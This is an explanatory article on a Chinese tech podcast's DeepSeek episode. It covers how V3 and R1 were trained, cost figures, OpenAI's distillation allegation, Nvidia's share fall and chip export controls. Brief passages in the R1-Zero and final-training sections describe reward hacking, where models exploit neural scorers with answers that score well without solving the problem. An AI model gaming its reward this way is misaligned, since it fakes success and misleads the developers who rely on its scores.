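# Hongjun's podcast Silicon Valley 101 on DeepSeek, open weights and US–China AI competition

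## The podcast, its DeepSeek episode and the basic terms

Silicon Valley 101 (硅谷101) is a Chinese-language podcast about technology and business. Liu Hongjun (刘泓君), a media professional who works in the United States and appears on the show as Hongjun, started it in 2020. The first episode came out on 10 February that year, according to 硅谷101's *Episode Archive*. On 5 February 2025, the show released E179, a conversation of a little over an hour about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. DeepSeek's newest model had just shaken the share price of Nvidia, the American firm that makes most of the chips on which AI models run. Hongjun's two guests, a university researcher and a seller of computing power, discussed how DeepSeek had built strong models cheaply, what that meant for the chip business, and DeepSeek's decision to let anyone download the models.

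### How the show works

Hongjun asks the questions and her guests supply most of the opinions. The show aims to hear from people who lived through events and people on the front line of an industry, according to its description in Rephonic's *硅谷101|中国版*, a directory page for the China edition. Its audience is sizeable for a show of this kind. In early 2026, the main feed ranked 32nd among technology podcasts on Apple's US chart, according to Rephonic's *硅谷101*, and the China edition ranked 14th on the Chinese one.

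The 硅谷101 episode *E230|1万亿收入预期背后* ("Behind the expectation of a trillion in revenue", 2026), recorded live at Nvidia's conference in March, gives a fair idea of the format. Hongjun questioned a venture investor, two start-up founders (one of them a former research director at Nvidia) and Alex Yeh, who runs GMI Cloud, a company that rents out AI chips. According to the notes on the cloud-provider part of the episode, these chips hold their value longer than the capital markets estimate. That may well be true, but anyone who owns many of them also has a reason to hope so. The notes end with a disclaimer that nothing in the episode is investment advice.

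Listeners sometimes catch errors that the host misses. Under E230, two of them complained that a guest had apparently said "encoder-decoder" when referring to the two stages in which a language model answers a request. Engineers call these stages prefill, when the model reads the request, and decode, when it writes the answer piece by piece. The slip is small, but a general interviewer who talks to specialists every week cannot check every technical statement on the spot, so a claim that goes unchallenged on the show has not necessarily been checked.

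Hongjun does not host every episode. According to Pod Engine's listing, in April 2025 she hosted one on diversity policies in American universities and companies, while a colleague, Liu Yiming, hosted one on the rocket company Rocket Lab. Some episodes have sponsors. The Chinese AI company Bairong paid for one in February 2026 on how AI agents threaten the software industry.

Her own opinions are easier to find outside the show. In July 2026, as the show's founder and chief executive, she moderated a panel in New York at an event on US–China business and AI. She argued there that the industry was moving from "Token Maxing" to "Token Efficient", roughly from using as much AI as possible to getting more out of each unit of it. Sina Finance (新浪财经), a Chinese financial news site linked to the event, reported her remarks in *《硅谷 101》创始人刘泓君：AI行业正从Token Maxing转向Token Efficient* (2026). She made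 them almost eighteen months after E179, so they don't show what she thought of DeepSeek at the time.

### DeepSeek and the terms its models brought into the news

DeepSeek is a start-up in Hangzhou. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had earlier built High-Flyer (幻方), one of China's largest quantitative hedge funds, which funds all of DeepSeek's work. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, described DeepSeek as more interested in basic research than in commercial products, with no plans to raise outside money. According to Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *DeepSeek*, few people in China's AI community talked about the company before December 2024. That changed with the releases of DeepSeek-V3 on 26 December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. By 26 January, the Chinese venture firm Shixiang had gathered dozens of researchers and investors for a closed-door discussion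 of the company.

V3 is a general language model of the kind behind ordinary chatbots. Such a model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. DeepSeek published V3's weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and adapt the model. That makes V3 an **open-weights** model. **Open source**, in the strict sense, requires releasing everything an outsider would need to study and rebuild the system, including the training data and code. V3 does not meet that standard because DeepSeek withheld its training data and part of its code, a point that comes up in *DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*, a listener's Chinese-language notes on an episode of American podcaster Lex Fridman's show.

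The distinction matters in Chinese discussions because 开源, the usual word for "open source", covers both cases in everyday use. Silicon Valley 101 applies it to DeepSeek in its blurb for E179. English writers do much the same. ChinaTalk, for example, wrote of DeepSeek's commitment to "open sourcing" all its models. In such sentences, the term nearly always refers to releasing a set of weights. A company that downloads them can run the model on its own machines without asking DeepSeek's permission, but it cannot inspect the training data or repeat the training to check the cost DeepSeek reported.

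R1, the second release, is a **reasoning model**, a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Given an algebra problem, R1 first shows the user its long working-out and then gives the result. DeepSeek got this behaviour largely through **reinforcement learning**, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The method suits mathematics and programming well because a computer can check a final number or run code against tests.

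**Distillation** means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek did this openly with R1. It had R1 write out solutions to many problems, used them to train smaller models that Alibaba and Meta had released, and published the results. In late January 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, alleged that DeepSeek had also distilled OpenAI's models without permission.

**Inference** is running a trained model to answer requests. A company trains a given model once, or a few times, but inference costs money for as long as people use it, and a reasoning model that writes several pages of working before a one-line answer needs more of it. Developers measure and price this work in **tokens**, the units of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek's prices per token were low enough to start a price war among Chinese AI companies, before most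 people outside China had heard of the company.

Both training and inference run on **GPUs**, or graphics processing units. These chips were first made for video games, but they suit AI because they can do a huge number of simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia dominates the market, partly because its chips are strong and partly because of CUDA, its software platform for programming them. Engineers who have written their code for CUDA need to do a lot of work to switch to another supplier. The number of GPUs available to DeepSeek was already in dispute. ChinaTalk relayed semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel's best guess that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, counting High-Flyer's computing clusters. That estimate doesn't show how many chips DeepSeek used for any one model.

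**Export controls** are government limits on selling listed goods or technology abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a version of a leading Nvidia chip with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to stay within the first limits. The United States extended the controls to cover the H800 a year after those limits were introduced. When DeepSeek produced a model that competed with American ones, many people judged the controls by it, as well as the company's engineering.

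### From the market fall to E179

On Monday 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. Mitch Leslie reported in *Chinese AI Model Shocks the World* (2025) that the drop took $589 billion off the company's value, the largest one-day loss in history. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, and in power companies also fell. Constellation Energy, the largest owner of nuclear plants in the United States, lost 20%. Leslie traces the sell-off to R1. V3 and DeepSeek's technical report on its training had been public for a month without a comparable effect on the market.

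E179 came out nine days after the fall. Its title, *DeepSeek技术解析：为何引发英伟达股价下跌？*, means "DeepSeek's technology explained: why did it trigger a fall in Nvidia's share price?" In the blurb, the producers argue that models like DeepSeek's will bring a boom in AI start-ups, which will push up demand for GPUs, and they ask why Nvidia's shares fell when they ought to have risen. This is a good question for an interview, but it assumes that cheap open models would increase demand for chips. In February 2025 that was a forecast, and many investors had just bet heavily against it.

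Chen Yubei (陈羽北), who teaches electrical and computer engineering at the University of California, Davis, spoke mainly about algorithms. John Yue, a founder of the start-up Inference.ai, spoke about computing power. Inference.ai found GPU capacity in other companies' data centres and sold access to customers who needed to train or run models. Yue therefore had a commercial reason to expect that cheaper models would bring more customers for GPUs, and the blurb's premise would suit a company like his. That is a reason to check his view against later figures, but it is still worth considering because he was in a position to see what AI developers were ordering, unlike most commentators that week.

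The account of the guests' arguments is based on the archive entry and a summary of the episode by Podwise, a service that generates podcast notes automatically. Such a summary can convey the gist of a position, but it is unreliable for exact wording, how firmly a guest held a view, or which of two guests first made a point.

### How much else the show said about DeepSeek

The show released 45 numbered episodes from E174 on 1 December 2024 to E218 on 14 December 2025, and E179 is the only one with DeepSeek in its title. The episode before it was about smart glasses at a Las Vegas trade fair, and the one after it, released eight days later, was about quantum computing. Neither export controls nor AI safety appears in any of the 45 episodes' titles or blurbs.

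But Hongjun and her colleagues kept returning to related subjects. 硅谷101's *Episode Archive* includes spring and summer episodes on Google's Gemini models and several on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. From later in the year, it includes episodes on open models for robots and start-ups struggling with the cost of inference, and two on the enormous sums going into American data centres. The producers were clearly interested in what AI costs to run and who profits from it. Politics came in mostly through trade and business, as in an April 2025 episode on Trump's tariffs and American manufacturing.

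The show had discussed government and control of technology before. In August 2020, when the first Trump administration moved to ban TikTok and WeChat, an early episode discussed whether the ban was constitutional, and the producers openly doubted the evidence for it in their blurb. In December 2023 the show spent an hour on OpenAI's governance, a month after the company's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive.

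The listings for 2026 are patchier. A New Year special counted the rise of open source among the main AI stories of 2025, along with the contest for talent in Silicon Valley and the scramble for energy. A February episode covered Clawdbot, an agent that takes control of a user's computer. Its blurb included the question of whether the user was inviting in a butler or a hacker, which is effectively a question about safety. That episode and a March one on how China came to lead the world in batteries appear on 硅谷101's page for its co-host *刘一鸣* (Liu Yiming). None of these entries mentions DeepSeek. They also stop before 24 April 2026, when DeepSeek released a version of V4. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, describes the release as DeepSeek's most significant update since the model that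 had shaken the markets, but one that still trailed American competitors on benchmarks.

Other interviewers covered the same news differently. When ChinaTalk interviewed the investor Kevin Xu for *DeepSeek: what it means and what happens next*, the published list of topics included the future of export controls and the tension in China's technology community between nationalism and a more cosmopolitan idea of open source. Neither subject appears in the title or blurb of E179, but a two-sentence blurb can't cover everything said in an hour, and Hongjun or her guests may have raised either one in passing.

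## How DeepSeek trained a strong model at low cost

According to Podwise's summary of E179, Hongjun's guests credited R1's success partly to a strong base model, V3, and partly to an efficient reinforcement learning method. They did not think DeepSeek had overturned the field. The argument most likely came from Chen Yubei, the guest who covered algorithms, and DeepSeek's papers describe the model and the method in enough detail to check it.

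### V3, the base model

A **base model** is the product of the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. It can continue a passage, but it has not yet been trained to follow instructions or work through problems. DeepSeek trained V3's base version on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024).

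V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about one in eighteen, on each token, whereas an ordinary language model uses all its parameters on every token. V3 does this with a design called **mixture-of-experts**. Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and a trained component called a router. The router scores how closely the token's internal representation matches a reference vector for each expert. Only the eight highest-scoring experts process the token, and the model adds up their outputs, weighted by score. V3 also has a shared part that processes every token.

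The arithmetic for each token depends on the number of active parameters, so training V3 takes roughly as much computation per token as training an ordinary model with 37 billion parameters, but V3 can store far more of what it learns. All 671 billion parameters must stay in memory, because any of them may be used for the next token.

The router can also keep choosing the same few experts, so that the others learn little and the GPUs that hold them stand idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on giving each expert a bias that affects whether the router selects it, but not how much its output counts. After every training step, the software lowered the bias of overloaded experts and raised that of underused ones.

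DeepSeek also saved on memory and communication. A language model keeps a record of earlier tokens as it writes, and in long texts this record takes up a lot of GPU memory. V3 stores it in compressed form. DeepSeek did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the space of the more common 16-bit ones, and it was the first to show that this works for a model of V3's size. Its engineers scheduled the work so that GPUs exchanged data while calculating, which reduced the delays caused by the H800's slow connections.

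Much of this refined earlier work. The French company Mistral released a mixture-of-experts model with 46.7 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, in late 2023, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025). DeepSeek had used both mixture-of-experts and the compressed record in V2, released in May 2024. The guests' view fits V3 well, since the model combined known ideas with a great deal of careful engineering.

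### R1-Zero and the group comparison

Before R1, DeepSeek trained an experimental model called R1-Zero. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team applied reinforcement learning directly to V3's base version, without first training it on worked solutions written by people. The team gave the model problems and asked it to write its reasoning before its answer. A program then scored each attempt by fixed rules. In mathematics, a final answer earned 1 if it matched the reference and 0 otherwise. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required places.

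The researchers used rules rather than another neural network to score the reasoning tasks. In long training runs, a model tends to find answers that a neural network scores highly but that don't solve the problem, a failure known as reward hacking. Rules are harder to exploit, but they limit the method to questions with checkable answers. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training set because it was too hard to check whether they were correct.

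The reinforcement learning method is called group relative policy optimization, or **GRPO**. For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers, and GRPO compared each one's reward with those of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage, which sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that answer. If one answer in a group of four is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. Training then makes the token choices in the right answer more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model keep training stable.

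The rarer a correct answer is in its group, the higher the formula scores it. If two of the four answers are right, those two get +1 each. If just one of 16 is right, it gets about +3.87. If all the answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the group about how to solve the problem.

That last case is why the base model matters so much. This kind of reinforcement learning can only strengthen correct solutions that the model already sometimes produces. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that if the right answer is among the base model's 15 or so most probable guesses, training can make it the top guess. The DeepSeek researchers largely agree, writing that V3's base version had been trained on a lot of mathematics and code, so it could generate plausible solutions for reinforcement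 learning to select from.

The standard alternative to GRPO, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how well an unfinished answer will turn out. This takes a lot of memory and computation, and the estimate is hard to make for long reasoning because the model may later reverse what it wrote at the start. GRPO replaces the second model with the group average. When Guo and colleagues compared the two methods on mathematics problems with a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse at a common default setting but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. So GRPO made training cheaper and easier, but probably did not give R1 an ability that PPO could not have.

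Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero made more than five million attempts. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and it increasingly checked and revised its work, though nobody had given it examples of doing so. The base model made this possible, but a 62-point rise is too large to attribute to the base model alone.

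### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and often switched between Chinese and English while reasoning. With R1, DeepSeek tried to fix these problems while keeping the problem-solving ability. The researchers alternated supervised training, in which a model imitates chosen examples, with more reinforcement learning, and tested each intermediate version. AlpacaEval, in the last column, uses another AI model to judge answers to general requests.

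| Version | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model, with rule-based rewards | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| Dev1 | Supervised training on thousands of readable examples of reasoning | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Dev3 | Supervised training on about 800,000 examples, a quarter of them not about reasoning | 78.1% | 62.1% |
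| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8% | 87.6% |

The researchers made Dev1's training examples from R1-Zero's correct and readable solutions. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a more natural style, and a language model used those as examples to rewrite the rest. Training on this small set made the model better at following instructions but worse at mathematics, and the next round of reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss. DeepSeek then sampled many answers from the improved model and kept the correct ones to train Dev3.

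The last stage needed neural networks to score responses, because no fixed rule can measure how helpful a letter is or whether a reply is harmless. DeepSeek used these networks only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that longer use led to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of these methods, similarly explains that the stages come in this order because softer rewards work only once the model has solid reasoning skills.

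R1 scored less than two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME. R1's extra training stages mainly turned a good problem-solver into a usable product, and relied on human annotators and supervised examples. Popular accounts of R1 teaching itself to reason from rewards alone describe R1-Zero better.

### Had DeepSeek overturned the field?

The guests answered no, and good evidence supports them. OpenAI had released o1, a reasoning model, in 2024, and R1 roughly matched it on AIME, scoring 79.8% to o1's 79.2%. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, part of a course on training language models, describes R1 as "a surprisingly fast o1 replication". The same lecture covers Kimi 1.5, a model trained with similar reinforcement learning that another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, presented the day R1 was released. If two companies arrived at much the same approach at the same time, others probably could have too.

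DeepSeek's contribution may be larger than "not overturned" suggests, because it published a detailed training recipe, which OpenAI had not done for o1. It also published evidence that a model could develop long reasoning without supervised examples of it, and other developers built on this work. In July 2026 Thinking Machines, the American start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling. Its mixture-of-experts design largely follows V3's, according to 字母AI (2026) in *沿用DeepSeek架构，美国大模型开始抄中国作业* ("Using DeepSeek's architecture, American models start copying China's homework"). Inkling trailed newer Chinese models on several benchmarks, so a good published design was not enough to put Thinking Machines ahead.

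### What the $5.576 million paid for

DeepSeek's best-known cost figure comes from a table in the V3 report. DeepSeek counted the hours its H800 chips spent on training and multiplied them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It later published the same calculation for R1 in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, a revised paper that appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. Chen and Yue could not have known the R1 figure when they spoke to Hongjun.

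| Training | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: later training as an assistant | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for R1's supervised stages | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
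| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The V3 figure is plausible, but it depends on the assumed price per GPU hour. DeepSeek used 2,048 GPUs, and 2.664 million GPU hours spread over that many chips comes to about 54 days, which agrees with its statement that the main training took less than two months. At $3 an hour, the full training would cost $8.4 million.

DeepSeek-AI states that the figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments on the design, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, R1, and the full price of buying the chips, since a rental rate covers only the weeks they were used for V3. During V3's later training, DeepSeek used an early R1-series model to teach V3 to reason. The figure omits the training of that model too, since 5,000 GPU-hours would not have been nearly enough to cover it.

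The $294,000 figure for R1 is even easier to misread because it covers only the step from V3's base version to R1. V3 had cost about nineteen times as much, bringing the total to about $5.9 million. The R1 cost table also lists only time on Nvidia's H800 chips, although the team had first tested its methods on a smaller model using A100s.

### Three kinds of efficiency

People arguing about DeepSeek's cost in early 2025 often mixed up three claims: that its models were cheap to train, that they were cheap to run, and that the company spent little overall.

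There is strong evidence that V3 and R1 were cheap to train, if we count only the final successful runs. DeepSeek published the training hours, the size of the cluster and the techniques that saved computation. The guests' explanation is also about this kind of efficiency.

The cost of running the models depends on how people use them. Mixture-of-experts cuts the arithmetic per token and the compressed record saves memory, so a company serving many users at once can spread the hardware cost over many requests. Someone running V3 alone at home still needs room for all 671 billion parameters, about 671 gigabytes at eight bits each. Reasoning also offsets some of the saving because it makes outputs longer. In the data for R1's large supervised stage, the mathematics examples averaged about 6,100 tokens and the general ones about 1,400. DeepSeek acknowledges that R1 sometimes overthinks simple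 questions.

Later prices suggest that DeepSeek kept this lead. In 2026, a version of its small V4-Flash model cost $0.14 per million tokens read and $0.27 per million written. At that price, a 6,100-token solution costs less than a fifth of a cent. Willison, in *34 posts tagged "deepseek"*, thought the model might be the best value for its level of intelligence. These prices may not reflect DeepSeek's costs, though, because a company can sell below cost to win customers.

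Little evidence suggests that DeepSeek's programme as a whole was cheap. If Dylan Patel's guess of 50,000 Hopper chips was right, V3's training cluster was about 4% of the company's supply, and the rest was presumably not idle. Pu Fan (2026), in *Deepseek，慌啥子嘛* ("DeepSeek, what's the rush?"), reports that several podcasts had called the $6 million figure a misreading and put the real cost at possibly hundreds of millions of dollars. That is a loose estimate from commentators, but the order of magnitude is believable for a company that had to pay for chips, staff and years of experiments. The same article covers DeepSeek's funding round of 100 billion yuan, completed in November 2026. Money raised almost two years after R1 can't show what R1 cost, but it does show that DeepSeek needed a great deal of capital despite its frugal training runs.

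### OpenAI's distillation allegation

OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models, but it made little of its evidence public. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' outputs to develop competing models. If the allegation is true, part of DeepSeek's efficiency came from work that OpenAI paid for.

In DeepSeek's revised R1 paper, Guo and colleagues write that the main training data for V3's base version consisted only of ordinary web pages and e-books. They acknowledge that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. They deny intentionally including synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of that training. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment from Science News.

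This denial covers the base model but not the examples that later taught V3 to behave as an assistant, some of which DeepSeek reused in R1. It therefore doesn't rule out that OpenAI's outputs entered R1's training through those examples. But copying is a poor explanation for R1-Zero's progress. The model wrote its own attempts, a program checked them, and accuracy rose by 62 points without a teacher model at that stage. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from users, which would have made it difficult to copy directly. Distillation could have given DeepSeek a better starting point, but most of the improvement in mathematics would still have had to come from reinforcement learning.

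Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, later made a similar accusation. According to the *'DeepSeek' directory*, an online bibliography, Anthropic's 2026 post accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million conversations from over 24,000 fake accounts. This makes OpenAI's earlier allegation somewhat more believable but doesn't prove it, because the totals combine all three companies and concern Anthropic's models, not OpenAI's.

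Before Hongjun recorded her episode, Bishop had included OpenAI and distillation among the topics of a Lunar New Year holiday special of *Sharp China*, a podcast on Chinese affairs. 硅谷101's title, blurb and tags for E179 mention neither topic, and they don't show that Chen or Yue took a view on whether DeepSeek had copied OpenAI.

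## Cheaper models, demand for chips and US export controls

According to the E179 blurb, open models would bring more AI start-ups and so more demand for GPUs. Each step is plausible, but total demand would rise only if the start-ups bought more chips than everyone else stopped needing.

### From open models to GPU orders

Good evidence supports the link between open models and start-ups. DeepSeek charged 90–95% less for R1 than OpenAI charged for o1, according to TMTPost's *Nvidia Wipes out Nearly $600 Billion in Market Value*. By the day of the crash, developers on the model-sharing site Hugging Face had made more than 500 variants of R1, which had been downloaded 2.5 million times in total. Many of these variants were surely experiments, not businesses. Still, others reached the same conclusion as the show's producers. *DeepSeek has called into question Big AI’s trillion-dollar assumption*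 (2025) relays the argument that cheaper methods would let far more developers build their own models and so increase demand for chips.

Start-ups need GPUs, whether they buy them or rent them from a company like John Yue's, but the largest buyers need far more. Elon Musk's company xAI had 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in one cluster, according to Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, while DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. It would take almost fifty start-ups with clusters the size of DeepSeek's to match xAI's. If the largest buyers decided that they had ordered too many chips, small customers could not quickly make up the difference. The brokerage Jefferies made roughly this point after the crash, warning that pressure on AI companies to justify their spending could slow the growth of data centres.

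### When a lower price raises spending

Suppose a company spends $1,000 a month on 100 million tokens, at $10 per million. The price then falls to $1 per million.

| Growth in use | Tokens a month | Monthly spending |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 500 million | $500 |
| 10 times | 1 billion | $1,000 |
| 20 times | 2 billion | $2,000 |

Total spending rises only if use grows more than tenfold. At the 95% discount on o1's price, it would have to grow more than twentyfold. Economists describe this with the **elasticity** of demand, which measures how strongly use responds to price. If the elasticity is a constant $\varepsilon$, a tenfold price cut multiplies spending by

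$$10^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

With an elasticity of 0.7, use grows about fivefold and spending halves, while at 1.3, use grows about twentyfold and spending doubles. The producers' argument holds only if the elasticity is above 1.

Kahn thought demand might well be that elastic. He cited the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed that people often use more of a resource in total once technology lets them use it more efficiently. Many companies had held back from AI because they could not find uses that paid for themselves, and Kahn expected lower prices to change that. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the same paradox on the day of the crash.

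Reasoning models make the threshold easier to reach because they generate more text per request. In R1's training data, the mathematics examples were a little over four times as long as the general ones. If a customer's answers grew by that factor, the customer would need to make only about 2.3 times as many requests to offset a tenfold fall in price.

Spending on tokens also differs from demand for GPUs, because a token's price can fall further than the GPU time needed to produce it. Nobody outside DeepSeek knew how much of its tenfold discount came from saving GPU time and how much from a thinner margin. If the GPU time per token fell fourfold, for example, GPU demand would rise once use grew more than fourfold.

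### CUDA and Nvidia's price premium

Nvidia's shares could have fallen even if investors expected it to sell more chips, because the company's value also depends on how much it can charge for each one. According to Podwise's summary of E179, the guests argued that DeepSeek threatened Nvidia's price premium because it may have bypassed CUDA. This was most likely Yue's argument, since he covered computing power. It is separate from the argument about start-ups and is the weaker of the two.

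Programmers usually write code for Nvidia's chips in CUDA's version of C++. Nvidia's compiler translates that code into a lower-level language, PTX (Parallel Thread Execution), and other Nvidia software turns the PTX into instructions for a particular GPU. Engineers who want finer control can write some PTX by hand. DeepSeek did this for the code that moved data between its GPUs, as its V3 report describes.

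DeepSeek skipped one layer of Nvidia's software, CUDA, and worked in the layer below, PTX, which also belongs to Nvidia. PTX code does not run directly on chips from AMD or Huawei. An anonymous commenter in the forum thread *DeepSeek's AI breakthrough bypasses industry-standard CUDA, uses assembly-like PTX programming instead* argued that DeepSeek was, if anything, more dependent on Nvidia than other developers. A forum comment is a poor authority, but code tuned by hand for one company's chips is indeed harder to move to another's.

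DeepSeek's engineering skill may transfer to other chips more easily than its code. In *DeepSeek Could Use Domestic Chinese Chips After Learning From NVIDIA’s GPUs*, Zafar relayed a report that the company's engineers could use their low-level expertise to get more out of Chinese GPUs. This proved difficult at first. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips, but persistent technical problems led it to return to Nvidia's chips for training while still using Huawei's for inference.

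DeepSeek's model designs also suit Nvidia's hardware. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel says that DeepSeek shaped the expert sub-networks in its model to fit Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips, and that Google's AI chips (TPUs) don't run the model well. His firm, SemiAnalysis, found that when DeepSeek released V4 in 2026, two popular open-source programs for serving models ran it well from the start in their versions for Nvidia's CUDA platform.

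Competition in inference was a more credible threat to the premium. Kahn put Nvidia's share of data-centre AI computing at more than 80%. But its advantage was smaller in running models than in training them, and rivals such as AMD and Groq claimed to run them faster and with less power. Even if Nvidia's share fell from 80% to 60%, though, its sales would hold steady if the whole market grew by a third.

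### Did DeepSeek cause the fall?

In Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued that DeepSeek's success was not obviously bad for Nvidia, whose chips it had used, and that a week was a strangely long time for Wall Street to take to react to R1. He thought it more likely that someone had tipped off traders about Donald Trump's plan for tariffs on chips made in Taiwan, where TSMC manufactures Nvidia's. TSMC's shares fell 12% that Monday. Trump announced the plan later that day, and Lee noticed that neither company's shares sold off a second time, as if traders already knew. He said he could not prove the theory.

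A simpler explanation for the delay is that DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app on Apple's US store over the weekend before the crash, so many people who had never read a technical report heard of the company just before markets opened. Tariffs on Taiwanese chips also don't explain well why Constellation Energy, which sells electricity, fell 20%. Investors who suddenly expected fewer data centres would have sold both Constellation and Nvidia. Tariffs would also have hurt AMD, another TSMC customer, but its shares fell only 6%. DeepSeek was probably the main cause, though rumours about tariffs may have added to the fall.

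Lee had better grounds for doubting that investors had read the news correctly. He noted that computing costs had fallen for sixty years while Intel and Nvidia grew, and he expected the same with tokens. In an interview that Fortune (2025) covered in February, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also argued that investors had misread R1. He said they had wrongly pictured AI as one big training run followed by inference, when reasoning models also need heavy computing after the first stage of training. Huang had an obvious interest in saying so, but R1's own training included such a later stage. By the time of the interview, Nvidia's shares had recovered most of their losses.

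### What happened to demand

The first sign that customers did not suddenly need fewer GPUs came within days. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published on 31 January, reported that H100 prices were soaring and that DeepSeek was getting much more daily traffic than Claude or Gemini.

Silicon Valley 101 returned to the subject in E212, released on 30 October 2025. Its title exaggerates by crediting American GDP growth entirely to a trillion-dollar boom in data-centre construction. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Spending on AI data centers is so massive*, made the narrower claim that this spending had contributed more to growth than shopping had. According to the E212 blurb in 硅谷101's archive, a very small number of technology companies and financial giants were having a disproportionate effect on the economy. This fits E179's prediction of rising demand, but the producers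 had expected start-ups to drive the boom.

Three weeks later, E215 covered where the money was coming from and whether the industry was heading for a bubble. This matters for testing the prediction because large chip orders show that buyers expect demand, but only later revenue can show whether they were right.

By Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026, shortage was the main theme. According to 硅谷101's notes for E230, Huang expected $1 trillion in orders for two generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, by the end of 2027, and inference was becoming a key source of Nvidia's revenue. A Vera Rubin system, according to the notes, is ten times as efficient as Blackwell at inference. Nvidia therefore expected to sell more hardware even as it made each token much cheaper to produce, which is the reasoning of E179 applied to Nvidia's own products.

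The bottleneck was CoWoS, the process TSMC uses to package a GPU together with its memory, and according to the notes, more spending could not quickly remove it. The notes attribute demand for GPUs to model training, video generation, AI coding and OpenClaw, the agent formerly called Clawdbot. The discussion also covered how Nvidia's advantage had spread from CUDA to the whole infrastructure of a data centre. An audience member asked whether coding agents would weaken CUDA, which was a sensible question because switching chips becomes much cheaper if an agent can rewrite a company's software for the new one.

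The broadest figures come from the research group Epoch AI. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), it estimates from data through mid-2026 that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Epoch AI puts this at 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The producers were right that cheap open models would not stop demand from rising, but the trend began before R1. If DeepSeek increased demand further, the effect is hard to see in these figures. Reasoning models, coding agents and the big companies' race to build would have raised chip sales without it, and a shortage of packaging would keep some of any extra demand from showing up in sales.

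### Why Nvidia made the H800

DeepSeek's chips also brought US export controls into the debate. The Commerce Department's October 2022 rules restricted chips that exceeded both a limit on computing power and a limit of 600 gigabytes a second on data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's H100 could exchange 900 gigabytes a second, so the company made the H800 for China, which had nearly the same computing power but was legal because it exchanged only 400.

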